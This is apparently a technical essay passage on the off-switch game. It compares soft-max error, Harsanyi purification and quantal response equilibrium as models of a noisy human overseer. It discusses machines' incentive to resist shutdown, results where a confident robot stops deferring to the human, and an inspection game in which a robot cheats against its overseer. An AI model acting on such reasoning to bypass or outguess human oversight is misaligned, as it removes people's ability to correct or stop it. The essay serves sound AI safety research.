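# Harsanyi's purification and soft-max error as models of the human in the off-switch game

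## The off-switch game and the noise in the human's choice

AI safety researchers use the off-switch game to study when a machine has reason to let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets it up between one robot and one human. The robot may act, shut itself down, or wait and let the human either approve the act or switch it off. Whether the robot does better by waiting depends on how well the human chooses, and people choose noisily. The same person, facing the same decision twice, may answer differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated that noise as error and described it with a formula called the soft-max rule. Another account from game theory, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is that choices look random because the person responds exactly to small gains and losses that nobody else can observe. Both accounts can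 predict the same choice frequencies, so behaviour alone may not show which of them describes the human.

The worry behind the off-switch game is that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that this holds even if nobody gave the machine an instinct for survival, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to solve the problem by adding terms to the machine's utility function, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave their robot the human's utility as its objective and left it uncertain about what that utility is.

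### Rules, payoffs and the incentive to wait

The robot moves first. If it acts at once, it bypasses the human, who receives a utility of U, which can be positive or negative. If it shuts itself down, she receives 0. If it waits, it tells her what it proposes to do, and she decides whether to allow it.

| Robot's move | Human would switch off | Human would let the act go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
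| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

These are the human's utilities, and the robot tries to maximize them. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution for it, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot with exact knowledge of U may need an off switch, because she may know some fact about the world that the robot lacks.

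Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the act go ahead when it is worth U to her. This function is her choice rule. If the robot waits, it can expect E[π(U)U]. Without her, it does best to act when E[U] is positive and to shut down otherwise, which gives max(E[U], 0). The deference incentive is the difference between the two:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits when Δ is positive and decides without her when Δ is negative. (The paper's prose describes Δ as the advantage of acting over the next best option, but the formula and all the results concern the advantage of waiting.)

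Suppose the robot could sell the human's old car today. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the sale being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Selling without waiting for her has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits and she always chooses correctly, only a good sale goes through, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Δ = 6 − 2 = 4. If she instead chooses wrongly 20% of the time, whether the sale is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, and Δ falls to 2. In general, with an error rate of e, Δ = 4 − 10e. The robot stops waiting once she errs more than 40% of the time, and if she chooses by flipping a coin, Δ is −1.

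The robot can gain from waiting only if the human's answer depends on U, and the coin-flipper's does not. If a human lets the act go ahead with any fixed probability p, whatever U is, then waiting gives pE[U], which can never exceed max(E[U], 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may well shut the robot down but gives it no information about whether the act was good.

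### A rational human, and a robot with no doubts

A rational human lets the act go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting gives E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold on average, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, and Δ cannot be negative. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, Δ is strictly positive. One can also write it as

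Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]),

the smaller of the expected gain that she would approve and the expected loss that she would veto. For the car these are 6 and 4.

The proof goes through however confident the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the act is good loses nothing by asking, and in the remaining 1% of cases it avoids a loss. Statisticians know the same argument as the theorem that free information never has negative value to someone who can use it or ignore it. Confidence does shrink the incentive, though. When the robot's belief is Gaussian,

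Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At μ = 1 this gives about 0.40 for σ = 2, 0.08 for σ = 1 and 0.004 for σ = 0.5.

Waiting has no cost in this game, which matters because the margin is so thin. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a cost of communication. With that cost, a robot that is certain of U never waits, even for a perfectly rational human.

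Certainty is also the case in which errors do the most harm to the incentive. Let the robot be sure that U equals some number u. The definition becomes Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0), and there are two cases:

- If u > 0, then Δ = π(u)u − u = −u(1 − π(u)).
- If u < 0, then Δ = π(u)u.

Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if the human is sure to make the right choice, approving the act in the first case and stopping it in the second. So a robot certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who may err, and is indifferent if she cannot err (Corollary 1). Equation 4 in the original paper has the two cases swapped. As printed, it would make Δ non-negative for every human, which contradicts the corollary.

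Benavoli and colleagues proved both results again in a setting where the robot learns the human's utility from a record of her past choices, and they also ran simulations. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and computed the robot's best move under four methods of estimation. The robot never waited under the method that keeps only a single best guess of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes waited under the other three, which keep some measure of uncertainty. The first outcome follows from Corollary 1. A designer can therefore produce a robot "certain of U" without meaning to, by choosing an estimator that discards the uncertainty.

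### The soft-max rule and the toddler in the car

Most real cases fall between the theorem and the corollary, because the robot has some doubt and the human is fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler could hardly recognise a fault in the driving or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The researchers add that the argument depends on the passenger's limited capacity to reason, and would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

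To put a number on this kind of fallibility they use the soft-max rule, also called the logit rule or Boltzmann rationality:

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β sets the scale of the noise. The human becomes rational as β approaches 0, and her choice approaches a fair coin flip as β grows without limit. Her error rate also depends on the stakes, because the odds of a correct choice are exp(|U|/β) to 1. With β = 5, she errs about 45% of the time when the act is worth 1 to her and about 12% of the time when it is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe her as someone who occasionally gets unimportant decisions wrong. In the car-sale example, where the stake is always 10, her error rate stays below the critical 40% when β is below about 24.7.

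Under this rule and a Gaussian belief, they find that Δ is highest when the robot is uncertain and the human nearly rational, and lowest when the robot is confident (small σ) and the human's choices are noisy (large β). Their Theorem 2 gives the exact balance. If μ is exactly 0, the robot does no worse by waiting at any level of noise, because it has no better guess of its own. They call human decision-making complex and hard to model, and they offer the soft-max rule as a very simple kind of suboptimality, not as a serious account of how people decide.

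### Types and the Harsanyi transformation

The robot does not know U, so this is a game of incomplete information, one in which some player does not know the payoffs. Such games once seemed intractable, and Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress of beliefs. If two firms do not know each other's costs, each must form a belief about the other's costs, then about the other's belief about its own costs, and so on.

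Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a move at the start of the game. Nature holds a lottery that fixes every player's *type*, meaning everything about a player that the others may not know, such as payoffs, resources and beliefs. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities. The players now know the rules in full and lack only information about one of the moves, a situation game theorists could already analyse. This rewriting, called the Harsanyi transformation, requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that they can all be derived from one common lottery.

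In the off-switch game the human's type is U. Nature draws it, the human sees it, and the robot knows only the distribution. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drew the game as a tree of this form, then applied the transformation again to the human's errors. They objected that a player who errs is not rational in the sense that game theory requires, so they replaced her with a rational player whose utility function is random. Nature gives her the true utility function u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. Because she has only two options, a person who maximises −u always picks the one that is worse under u. A human who errs one time in five is therefore modelled as a rational player whose utility function is −u one time in five.

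Wängberg and colleagues use this device to reduce the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that U is non-negative, the average gain when it is, the average loss when it is not, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. They present the result as valid for any belief and any pattern of irrationality. That seems too strong, because multiplying her average accuracy by the average gain is only correct if her accuracy does not vary with the size of the gain, and under the soft-max rule it does. If U is equally likely to be 1 or 19 and β = 5, she approves the act about 76% of the time and the average gain is 10, so their formula gives waiting a value of 7.6. The true value is about 9.6, because nearly all her errors occur when U is only 1. The robot's incentive therefore depends on when she errs as well as how often.

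Harsanyi's purification theorem, from 1973, is easy to confuse with his transformation. The theorem shows that mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, are limits of pure equilibria in games with small, private random payoffs. It has conditions that a particular game may fail to meet. The transformation is a way to write down a game, and one can carry it out without learning anything about how the players will behave. The second step taken by Wängberg and colleagues resembles purification because it turns one person's random choice into a definite choice by a person of random type. They correctly describe it as a special case of the transformation. It does not require the human to be randomising in equilibrium.

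### Random utility, and two readings of the same noise

Economists have long used a similar device, the random utility model, to study choices between buses and cars or between occupations. In this model, a person picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed utility and a random term. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits utility into a part the researcher knows, up to some parameters, and a part the researcher treats as random.

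The soft-max rule is a model of this kind. Give the option "let the act go ahead" the utility U + ε₁ and the option "switch off" the utility 0 + ε₀, where ε₁ and ε₀ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (also called Extreme Value Type I) with scale β. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x/β)). The human lets the act go ahead when ε₀ < U + ε₁. To find the probability of that, fix ε₁, write z = exp(−ε₁/β), and average over z, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1:

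π(U) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z) · exp(−z·exp(−U/β)) dz = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

This is exactly the soft-max rule. Only the difference ε = ε₁ − ε₀ affects her choice, and the difference of two Gumbel terms has a logistic distribution, a standard fact that Heckman (2023) lists in *Probabilistic Choice Models* among the Gumbel's useful features. She therefore lets the act go ahead when U + ε > 0, where we call ε the disturbance. If ε is instead Gaussian with standard deviation τ, then π(U) = Φ(U/τ), a curve of much the same shape. With only two options, her choices don't determine the distributions of the two separate terms, because a pair of mirror-image Gumbel terms, with the long tail on the other side, has the same logistic difference.

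The derivation does not specify what ε is. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for their Nobel prize in economics, describes an old disagreement about this. Psychologists in the tradition of Thurstone and Luce held that individual choice is intrinsically probabilistic. McFadden, who built the modern econometrics of such choices, treated the individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. Both views give the same forecast of how many commuters will take the bus.

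The robot needs to consider why the human might say no, as well as how likely she is to do so. Suppose it is confident that selling the car is worth +10 to her, but she says no when it asks. She may have a reason the robot cannot see, such as a sister who has just asked to borrow the car for the summer. On this *payoff reading*, ε is part of her welfare, and the sale is worth U + ε to her. Or she may have misread the message on her phone. On this *error reading*, ε swayed her choice but did not affect her welfare, so the sale was still worth U. The two kinds of human could say no equally often at every value of U, so the frequency of her refusals would not show whether she is rational with payoffs nobody else can see or a person who makes mistakes. The robot's reason to wait for her may still differ between the two cases.

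## Test whether Harsanyi's theorem covers the human's decision

Harsanyi's purification theorem is the best-known result that explains random-looking choices by small private payoffs, but it gives the payoff reading only limited support. The theorem concerns players whose opponents' behaviour keeps them close to indifference. The human in the off-switch game knows U and is close to indifference only when U is very near 0. For other values of U, she almost always makes the right choice if the disturbances to her payoffs are small.

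### Why mixed equilibria seemed odd

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks T or B and Column picks L or R. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell one of the players would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. If Column plays L with probability q, then T is worth 3q to Row and B is worth 1 − q, so Row is indifferent when q = 1/4. If Row plays T with probability p, then L is worth 1 − p to Column and R is worth p, so Column is indifferent when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row plays T half the time and Column plays L a quarter of the time.

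Equilibria of this kind raise two puzzles. People in such situations do not seem to randomize. And a player who did randomize would have no reason to use the prescribed odds, because at equilibrium all odds give that player the same expected payoff. The prescribed odds do not depend on the player's own payoffs. If Row's payoff at (T, L) rises from 3 to 9, Row still plays T half the time, but Column's probability of playing L falls from 1/4 to 1/10.

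Harsanyi answered that the payoffs in such a table are approximate and leave out slight private inclinations that vary from one occasion to the next. A player who follows these inclinations has a definite best choice nearly every time and never needs to flip a coin, which deals with the first puzzle. The theorem deals with the second by showing that the players' frequencies end up close to the equilibrium odds without anyone aiming for them.

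### The theorem and its conditions

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a game with finitely many players and actions, in which player i receives the payoff gᵢ(a) when the players choose the combination of actions a. In the disturbed version, player i receives gᵢ(a) + ηᵢ(a). Player i sees the disturbance ηᵢ before choosing, while the others know only its distribution. The disturbances must be independent across players, and their distributions must be continuous so that exact ties between actions have probability zero.

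Suppose α is a regular equilibrium of the original game, and the disturbances shrink to zero along a sequence of disturbed games. Then, for any positive margin, every disturbed game far enough along the sequence has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which each combination of actions occurs with a frequency within that margin of its probability under α.

Whether an equilibrium is "regular" depends on a set of products. Each player has a reference action, chosen from the actions that the player uses in equilibrium. For every other action, the product is its probability times its payoff advantage over the reference action. At an equilibrium all these products are zero, because an action with a positive probability has no advantage or disadvantage. The equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian, the matrix of the products' derivatives, has a non-zero determinant there. In the example, with B and R as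 reference actions, the products are p(4q − 1) and q(1 − 2p), and the determinant at p = 1/2, q = 1/4 is 1. The condition is mild for games written as tables. Harsanyi showed that if the payoffs in such a game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, every equilibrium is regular with probability one.

To see the theorem at work, add one disturbance to Row's payoff from T and another to Column's payoff from L. Both are uniform on [−e, e] and independent, where e now stands for the largest possible disturbance. Row plays T when its disturbance exceeds 1 − 4q, and Column plays L when its disturbance exceeds 2p − 1. The frequencies must therefore satisfy

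p = 1/2 + (4q − 1)/(2e) and q = 1/2 − (2p − 1)/(2e),

and the solution is

p = 1/2 + e/(2e² + 4) and q = 1/4 + e²/(4e² + 8).

At e = 1, Row plays T when its disturbance is above −1/3 and Column plays L when its disturbance is above 1/3, so P(T) = 0.667 and P(L) = 0.333. At e = 0.1, P(T) = 0.525 and P(L) = 0.251. As e goes to zero, P(T) tends to 1/2 and P(L) to 1/4.

Small disturbances can produce so much apparent randomness because the payoff gaps shrink along with them. Ignoring the disturbance, Column loses 2p − 1 by playing L instead of R, which is 0.333 at e = 1 and about 0.050 at e = 0.1. The gap shrinks because each player's reactions keep the other near indifference. If the loss were much larger than the disturbances, Column would never play L, Row would respond by playing B, and L would become attractive again.

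### The short proof

*A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) simplified Harsanyi's original argument. *Regular Markov perfect equilibria* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) extended that proof to games that move between states over time. If the players in those games give no weight to the future, the argument is again about a single round, and it runs as follows.

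Let f be the list of products described above, together with the requirement that each player's probabilities add up to 1. The equilibrium α is then a zero of f. For the disturbed game, let g(σ) give the probability that each action is a player's best reply when the others play σ. An equilibrium of the disturbed game is a point where g(σ) = σ, which is a zero of h(σ) = g(σ) − σ. The function h is continuous because ties have probability zero. It remains to show that h has a zero close to α.

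Draw a region O around α, small enough to meet three requirements:

- f has no other zero in O.
- Actions that the players use under α keep a positive probability throughout O.
- Actions that are strictly worse than the reference action under α remain so throughout O.

Because α is regular, a result from topology implies that h has a zero in O if no blend th + (1 − t)f, with t between 0 and 1, is zero anywhere on the boundary of O.

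Suppose some blend vanished on the boundary for arbitrarily small disturbances. Then some sequence of the boundary points where this happens would converge to a boundary point σ̂. An action that is worse than the reference action at σ̂ by more than ψ can be the best reply only if the disturbances make up the gap. The probability of that is at most 2E[max|η|]/ψ, which goes to zero as the disturbances shrink, so the action must have probability zero at σ̂. But σ̂ is not a zero of f, so some player must have an action that does strictly better than the reference action.

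At points close to σ̂, the entries for that player's best replies have a positive sum in f, because the player uses these actions and they beat the reference action. Their sum in h is also positive, because g puts almost all its probability on best replies, while σ̂ leaves some for the reference action. A blend of two positive sums cannot be zero, and this contradiction completes the proof.

### A human who knows that U is 0.3

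Suppose the human has the same kind of disturbance, uniform on [−e, e], and knows that the act is worth U = 0.3 to her apart from the disturbance. She lets it go ahead when ε > −0.3, which has probability 0.65 at e = 1, 0.8 at e = 0.5, and 1 once e is 0.3 or less. Her payoff gap stays at 0.3 however small the disturbances become, because it doesn't depend on any other player's behaviour.

This result holds for any distribution, not just the uniform one. A human with U > 0 chooses wrongly only if ε ≤ −U, which has probability at most E|ε|/U. This is the inequality from the proof, applied to a fixed gap. With logistic disturbances, which give the soft-max rule exactly, the human approves an act worth 0.3 with probability 0.73 when β = 0.3, 0.95 when β = 0.1 and more than 0.9999 when β = 0.03.

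The human's decision on its own is a one-player game, so the theorem can apply to it. The only product to check for regularity is the probability of the wrong choice times −|U|, and its derivative with respect to that probability is −|U|. Her equilibrium is therefore regular whenever U ≠ 0, and it is also pure. The theorem covers her decision in that sense, but it implies that a human with slight private inclinations almost always chooses correctly. It cannot produce a soft-max probability strictly between 0 and 1 at a fixed U ≠ 0.

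At U = 0 the human is indifferent, but the derivative is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Her probability of approving is P(ε > 0), which depends on the shape of the disturbance however small it is. It is 1/2 if the disturbance is symmetric and 0.9 if the disturbance is positive nine times out of ten. By contrast, the frequencies in Row and Column's game tend to 1/2 and 1/4 as the disturbances shrink, whatever their shape.

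As the disturbances shrink, this kind of noise also vanishes from the robot's point of view, even if the robot does not know U and thinks it may be close to 0. Disturbances of at most e can change the human's choice only when U lies between −e and e. If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that U lies in that range is about 8% at e = 0.1 and 0.8% at e = 0.01.

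In the car sale, a uniform disturbance would have to range up to about 16.7 in either direction to account for a human who answers wrongly one time in five when the sale is worth +10 or −10. Private considerations that large may well exist, and the sister who wants to borrow the car could be one. But that is a factual claim about the human, and a theorem about vanishing disturbances is no evidence for it. An analyst who keeps the disturbances at a fixed size is using the random utility model.

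Game theorists also use "purification" in another sense, which could be confused with Harsanyi's. Robert Aumann and four co-authors showed in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) that, under fairly weak conditions on what players can observe, a pure strategy can replace any mixed one with hardly any effect on anyone's expected payoff. A human who approves with probability 0.65 could instead glance at her watch and approve only during the first 39 seconds of each minute. She would no longer be randomising, but at U = 0.3 her expected payoff would still be 0.195, compared with 0.3 if she always approved. This kind of replacement leaves the loss from her choice rule unchanged and gives her no reason to follow it.

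### Games with several moves, and the robot's ties

The off-switch game is sequential, and Harsanyi's theorem is less useful for such games. The payoff table of a sequential game usually contains exact ties, because two strategies that differ only after a move nobody makes give the same payoffs. The result that almost all games are regular does not cover tables with these built-in ties.

In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add independent disturbances to every player's payoff at every possible end of the game. They call a strategy profile purifiable if equilibria of the disturbed games approach it along at least one sequence of shrinking disturbances. In games of perfect information with generic payoffs, where no player moves more than once along any path, the only purifiable profile is the one found by backward induction. This method finds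 the last mover's best choice first and then works back to the start. In such a game the last mover never randomises.

This result does not cover the off-switch game, even though the robot moves once and the human moves once after it. The word "generic" excludes ties, and the off-switch game contains them by design. Acting at once and waiting for an approval both give U, while shutting down and waiting for a veto both give 0. The robot also lacks perfect information because it does not know U.

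Looking only at the human's node avoids both problems. When she chooses, the robot has already moved and nobody moves after her. She compares U + ε with 0, and the inequality above shows that her probability of choosing wrongly goes to zero. This argument does not use the robot's payoffs or beliefs, and it does not need the two players' disturbances to be independent. On the payoff reading they would not be independent, because a robot that takes the human's utility as its own objective would also take on her disturbance, making the two perfectly correlated.

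A more general theorem, from Dilmé's *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (2025), leads to the same conclusion. It allows ties but requires the disturbances to range widely enough that every strategy is strictly best for some rare type of player. With such disturbances, in finite games where each player moves at most once along any path, the purifiable equilibria have the same outcomes as the sequential equilibria, in which every player chooses optimally wherever they might have to move. The off-switch game meets these conditions if U can take only finitely many values, as in the car example, and the robot has its own disturbances. Whenever the robot waits in such an equilibrium, the human approves every act with U > 0 and vetoes every act with U < 0.

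The restriction to one move each matters. Dilmé discusses a game, originally from Philip Reny, in which both players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 can end the game for a payoff of 2 each or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can end it for 1 each or pass the move back. Player 1 then chooses between 3 each and 0 each. Backward induction leads to 3 each, but the outcome in which player 1 stops immediately for 2 each is also purifiable.

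Suppose player 1 is a robot that can either act alone or consult a human, player 2, and then finish the job. If sound robots never consult her, the only robots that do are rare ones with odd payoffs. Most of these would botch the job, so she is right to stop any robot that asks, and a sound robot that knows this is right not to ask. Purification therefore allows a human to veto an action that would have gone well, provided that the robot moves again after consulting her. Her veto is still a definite response to what she has inferred about the robot, not a random choice.

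### Oversight as a conflict

The case for applying purification to human overseers is strongest when the human and the robot have different goals. Game theorists model these situations as inspection games. Suppose a robot can comply or cheat, and a human can inspect its work or trust it. She loses 1 whenever she inspects, but inspecting always prevents the damage. If the robot cheats and she trusts it, she loses 10 and the robot gains 1. If she catches it cheating, the robot loses 3. Payoffs are listed with hers first.

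| | Robot complies | Robot cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −3 |
| Human trusts | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

Like Row and Column's game, this one has no stable pair of definite choices. In the only equilibrium, she inspects a quarter of the time and the robot cheats a tenth of the time. This equilibrium is regular, so Harsanyi's theorem applies in full. Suppose her cost of inspecting varies slightly with how busy she is, and the robot's gain from cheating varies slightly too. Her choice then looks random, but her workload determines it. With uniform disturbances of at most 0.1, she inspects about 27% of the time and the robot cheats about 9.5% of the time.

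Doraszelski and Escobar analyze a conflict of this type in economics. Two firms share a market that can support only one of them, and each may leave in any period and collect a scrap value. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm decides at random whether to leave. If a monopolist earns 1 per period, firms sharing the market earn nothing, the scrap value is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, then each firm leaves with probability 1/9 per period. Doraszelski and Escobar show that this equilibrium is regular, and therefore that small private differences in payoffs can account for the firms' apparently random exits.

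The human's noise can therefore be purified in some oversight problems, but not in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their robot's objective is the human's utility, so it gains nothing by outguessing her. For the same reason, an older explanation of mixing, that players randomise to hide their intentions, doesn't apply. Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines that explanation with Harsanyi's by letting players differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their strategy. In the off-switch game, the robot has already moved when the human chooses, and it would use advance knowledge of her strategy only to serve her better.

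Even in the inspection game, the human randomises over whether to look. Once she has looked and knows what the robot's proposal is worth to her, she is in the same position as someone who knows that U = 0.3. Her inspection rate also responds to higher stakes differently from a soft-max probability. If the damage from missed cheating doubles to 20, she still inspects a quarter of the time, and the robot's cheating rate falls to 5%. Under the soft-max rule, higher stakes for the human make her own choices more accurate.

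### Repeated decisions

The argument about the human's node assumed that nothing follows her choice. If she meets the robot again, she might veto an act worth 0.3 today because the veto improves the robot's behaviour tomorrow. The future benefit could then exactly offset today's loss and leave her indifferent, which would make mixing possible again. Whether such mixing can be purified depends on what the players remember.

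*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) uses the example of a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in every period. The competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the store accommodates it, and 0 if it enters and the store fights. The store gets 1 if the competitor stays out, gets 0 if the store accommodates entry, and loses c if the store fights. Each competitor knows only what happened in the previous period. In some equilibria, the store fights half the time, and competitors enter more often after an accommodation than after a fight. The difference in entry rates is just large enough to make the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating.

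None of these equilibria survives small private disturbances. The next competitor sees only the store's latest action, so the store faces the same future after two histories that differ only further back. With a disturbance, the store almost always has one strictly best action, so it acts the same way after both. A competitor then learns nothing useful from the previous period and acts the same way whatever it saw. Since fighting can't deter future entry, the store always accommodates and every competitor enters. The general theorem states that in games of perfect information where at most one player's strategy depends on the distant past, purifiable equilibria must be Markov, which means that behaviour depends only on the current state of the game.

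Results for simultaneous moves are more mixed. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma, Second Version* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2006) examines equilibria in which both players randomise based only on the previous round. For almost all distributions of the disturbances, no equilibrium of the disturbed game with the same one-round memory approximates these equilibria. But if players in the disturbed game can remember everything, any equilibrium in which they always give every action some probability is purifiable.

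Doraszelski and Escobar found a mixed equilibrium of the same game that is purifiable with very little memory. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −g. In this equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability √(g/(δ(1 + g))), where δ is the discount factor, until someone defects, and then both defect forever. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the probability is about 0.61.

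A repeated off-switch game would still not give the soft-max rule. Suppose that the robot never learns U, the value of today's act, and that U is unrelated to the value of later acts. The robot's future behaviour can then depend on the human's answer but not on U, so after any given history, a veto has the same future advantage F over an approval whatever the value of U. She approves when U > F, vetoes when U < F, and is indifferent when U = F. Small private disturbances blur that threshold slightly, but they do not spread her errors across the whole range of U as the soft-max rule does.

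## Compare purification with quantal response equilibrium

Unlike purification, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can describe a human who knows that U is 0.3 and still has a lasting chance of vetoing the act. QRE puts a random utility model inside a game and keeps the disturbances at a fixed size. Its equations are close to those of Harsanyi's disturbed games, and they also leave open whether a disturbance is a real payoff or a mistake. Most users of QRE never have to choose between the two readings because the answer doesn't matter to the players in their games, but it does matter to the robot in the off-switch game.

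### Noisy players who expect noise

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defined QRE as a fixed point. Each player has a belief about how often the others choose each action, uses it to calculate expected payoffs, and chooses noisily based on those payoffs. The players are in equilibrium if the resulting frequencies match the beliefs. Nash equilibrium also requires beliefs to match frequencies, but players use only their best actions.

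Let uⱼ(σ) be a player's expected payoff from action j when the others play according to σ. The player privately sees a disturbance εⱼ for each action and takes the action with the highest uⱼ(σ) + εⱼ. The probability that the player chooses each action therefore depends on σ and on the distribution of the disturbances. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a profile σ that assigns every player exactly these probabilities. Since the probabilities vary continuously with σ, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a QRE exists.

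The logit form follows from independent Gumbel disturbances with scale 1/λ. The calculation that gave the soft-max rule for two options extends to any number of actions and gives

σⱼ = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where the sum includes j itself and λ = 1/β. In a game, however, the payoffs on the right depend on the other players' probabilities, so one has to solve the equations for all players together.

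In Row and Column's game, write p for the probability that Row plays T and q for the probability that Column plays L. T is better than B by 4q − 1, and L is better than R by 1 − 2p. A logit QRE therefore satisfies

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(4q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

In the first equation p rises with q, and in the second q falls as p rises, so each λ has exactly one solution.

| λ | P(T) | P(L) |
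|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.663 | 0.419 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.250 |

The frequencies tend to 1/2 and 1/4, the same limit as under purification, and for the same reason. Column keeps playing L a quarter of the time only if λ(2p − 1) stays near ln 3, so the loss from playing L must shrink to about 1.1/λ. The two theories differ more in games with several equilibria. By Harsanyi's theorem, every regular equilibrium has a nearby equilibrium in the disturbed game, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in generic games the logit form selects one Nash equilibrium, which one finds by following the solutions from λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, as λ grows.

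At moderate noise, QRE also predicts that Row's mix depends on Row's own payoffs. Raising Row's payoff at (T, L) from 3 to 9 leaves Row's Nash mix unchanged, but in the logit QRE with λ = 1, it raises P(T) from 0.66 to 0.89 and lowers P(L) from 0.42 to 0.31. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) proved that this "own-payoff effect" holds in games of this type for a wide class of noisy choice rules, not just the logit.

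### A Bayesian game whose disturbances keep their size

A QRE built from additive disturbances is also an equilibrium of a game with private payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey's *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) presents this as an equivalence between QRE and Bayesian games with perturbed payoffs. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) lists the conditions for this equivalence. The disturbances must be independent across players, each player must see only their own, and everyone must know the undisturbed payoffs and the distributions of the disturbances. Under those conditions, choosing the highest uⱼ(σ) + εⱼ is rational in a game where εⱼ is part of the payoff.

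Row and Column's game with uniform disturbances fits this description. At e = 1, its equilibrium frequencies, 0.667 and 0.333, are a QRE of the original game. Harsanyi's theorem uses such an equilibrium as one step in a sequence in which e goes to zero, whereas a researcher using QRE sets e to the value that best fits the data. Goeree and colleagues write that the random elements in QRE are "not removed in some limit".

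As Liu and Maccheroni (2023) point out in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, QRE gives each of a player's actions one disturbance, while Harsanyi gives one to each combination of everybody's actions. In Harsanyi's model, Row could have an unusual liking for (T, L) and none for (T, R), and the effect on Row's choice depends on how often Column plays L. The distinction disappears for the human in the off-switch game, because nobody moves after her and each of her two answers leads to a single outcome.

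The equivalence has limits. Under a noisy choice rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, a player picks each action with probability proportional to its payoff. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the player picks the worse action a third of the time. Adding 10 to both payoffs raises that to 11/23, or 48%. Additive disturbances with a fixed distribution cannot produce this change, because under them the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the payoffs, which is still 1. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give Luce's rule as an example of a QRE that is not a Bayesian equilibrium of this kind.

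Economists distinguish *structural* QRE, which starts from disturbances, from *regular* QRE, which starts from the choice probabilities. Liu and Maccheroni associate structural QRE with rational choosers whose utility is random, and regular QRE with choosers of limited rationality whose utility is fixed, a difference they think the literature has underemphasised. The soft-max rule belongs to both classes, so this distinction does not settle whether a soft-max human has random utility or limited rationality.

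### What the disturbances stand for

McKelvey and Palfrey have described the noise both as error and as perturbed payoffs. In the abstract of their 1996 paper, they write that individuals "do not always play best responses to the strategies of their opponents", which sounds like error. But the same abstract compares QRE to Bayesian games in which every player does best-respond, given their own perturbed payoffs.

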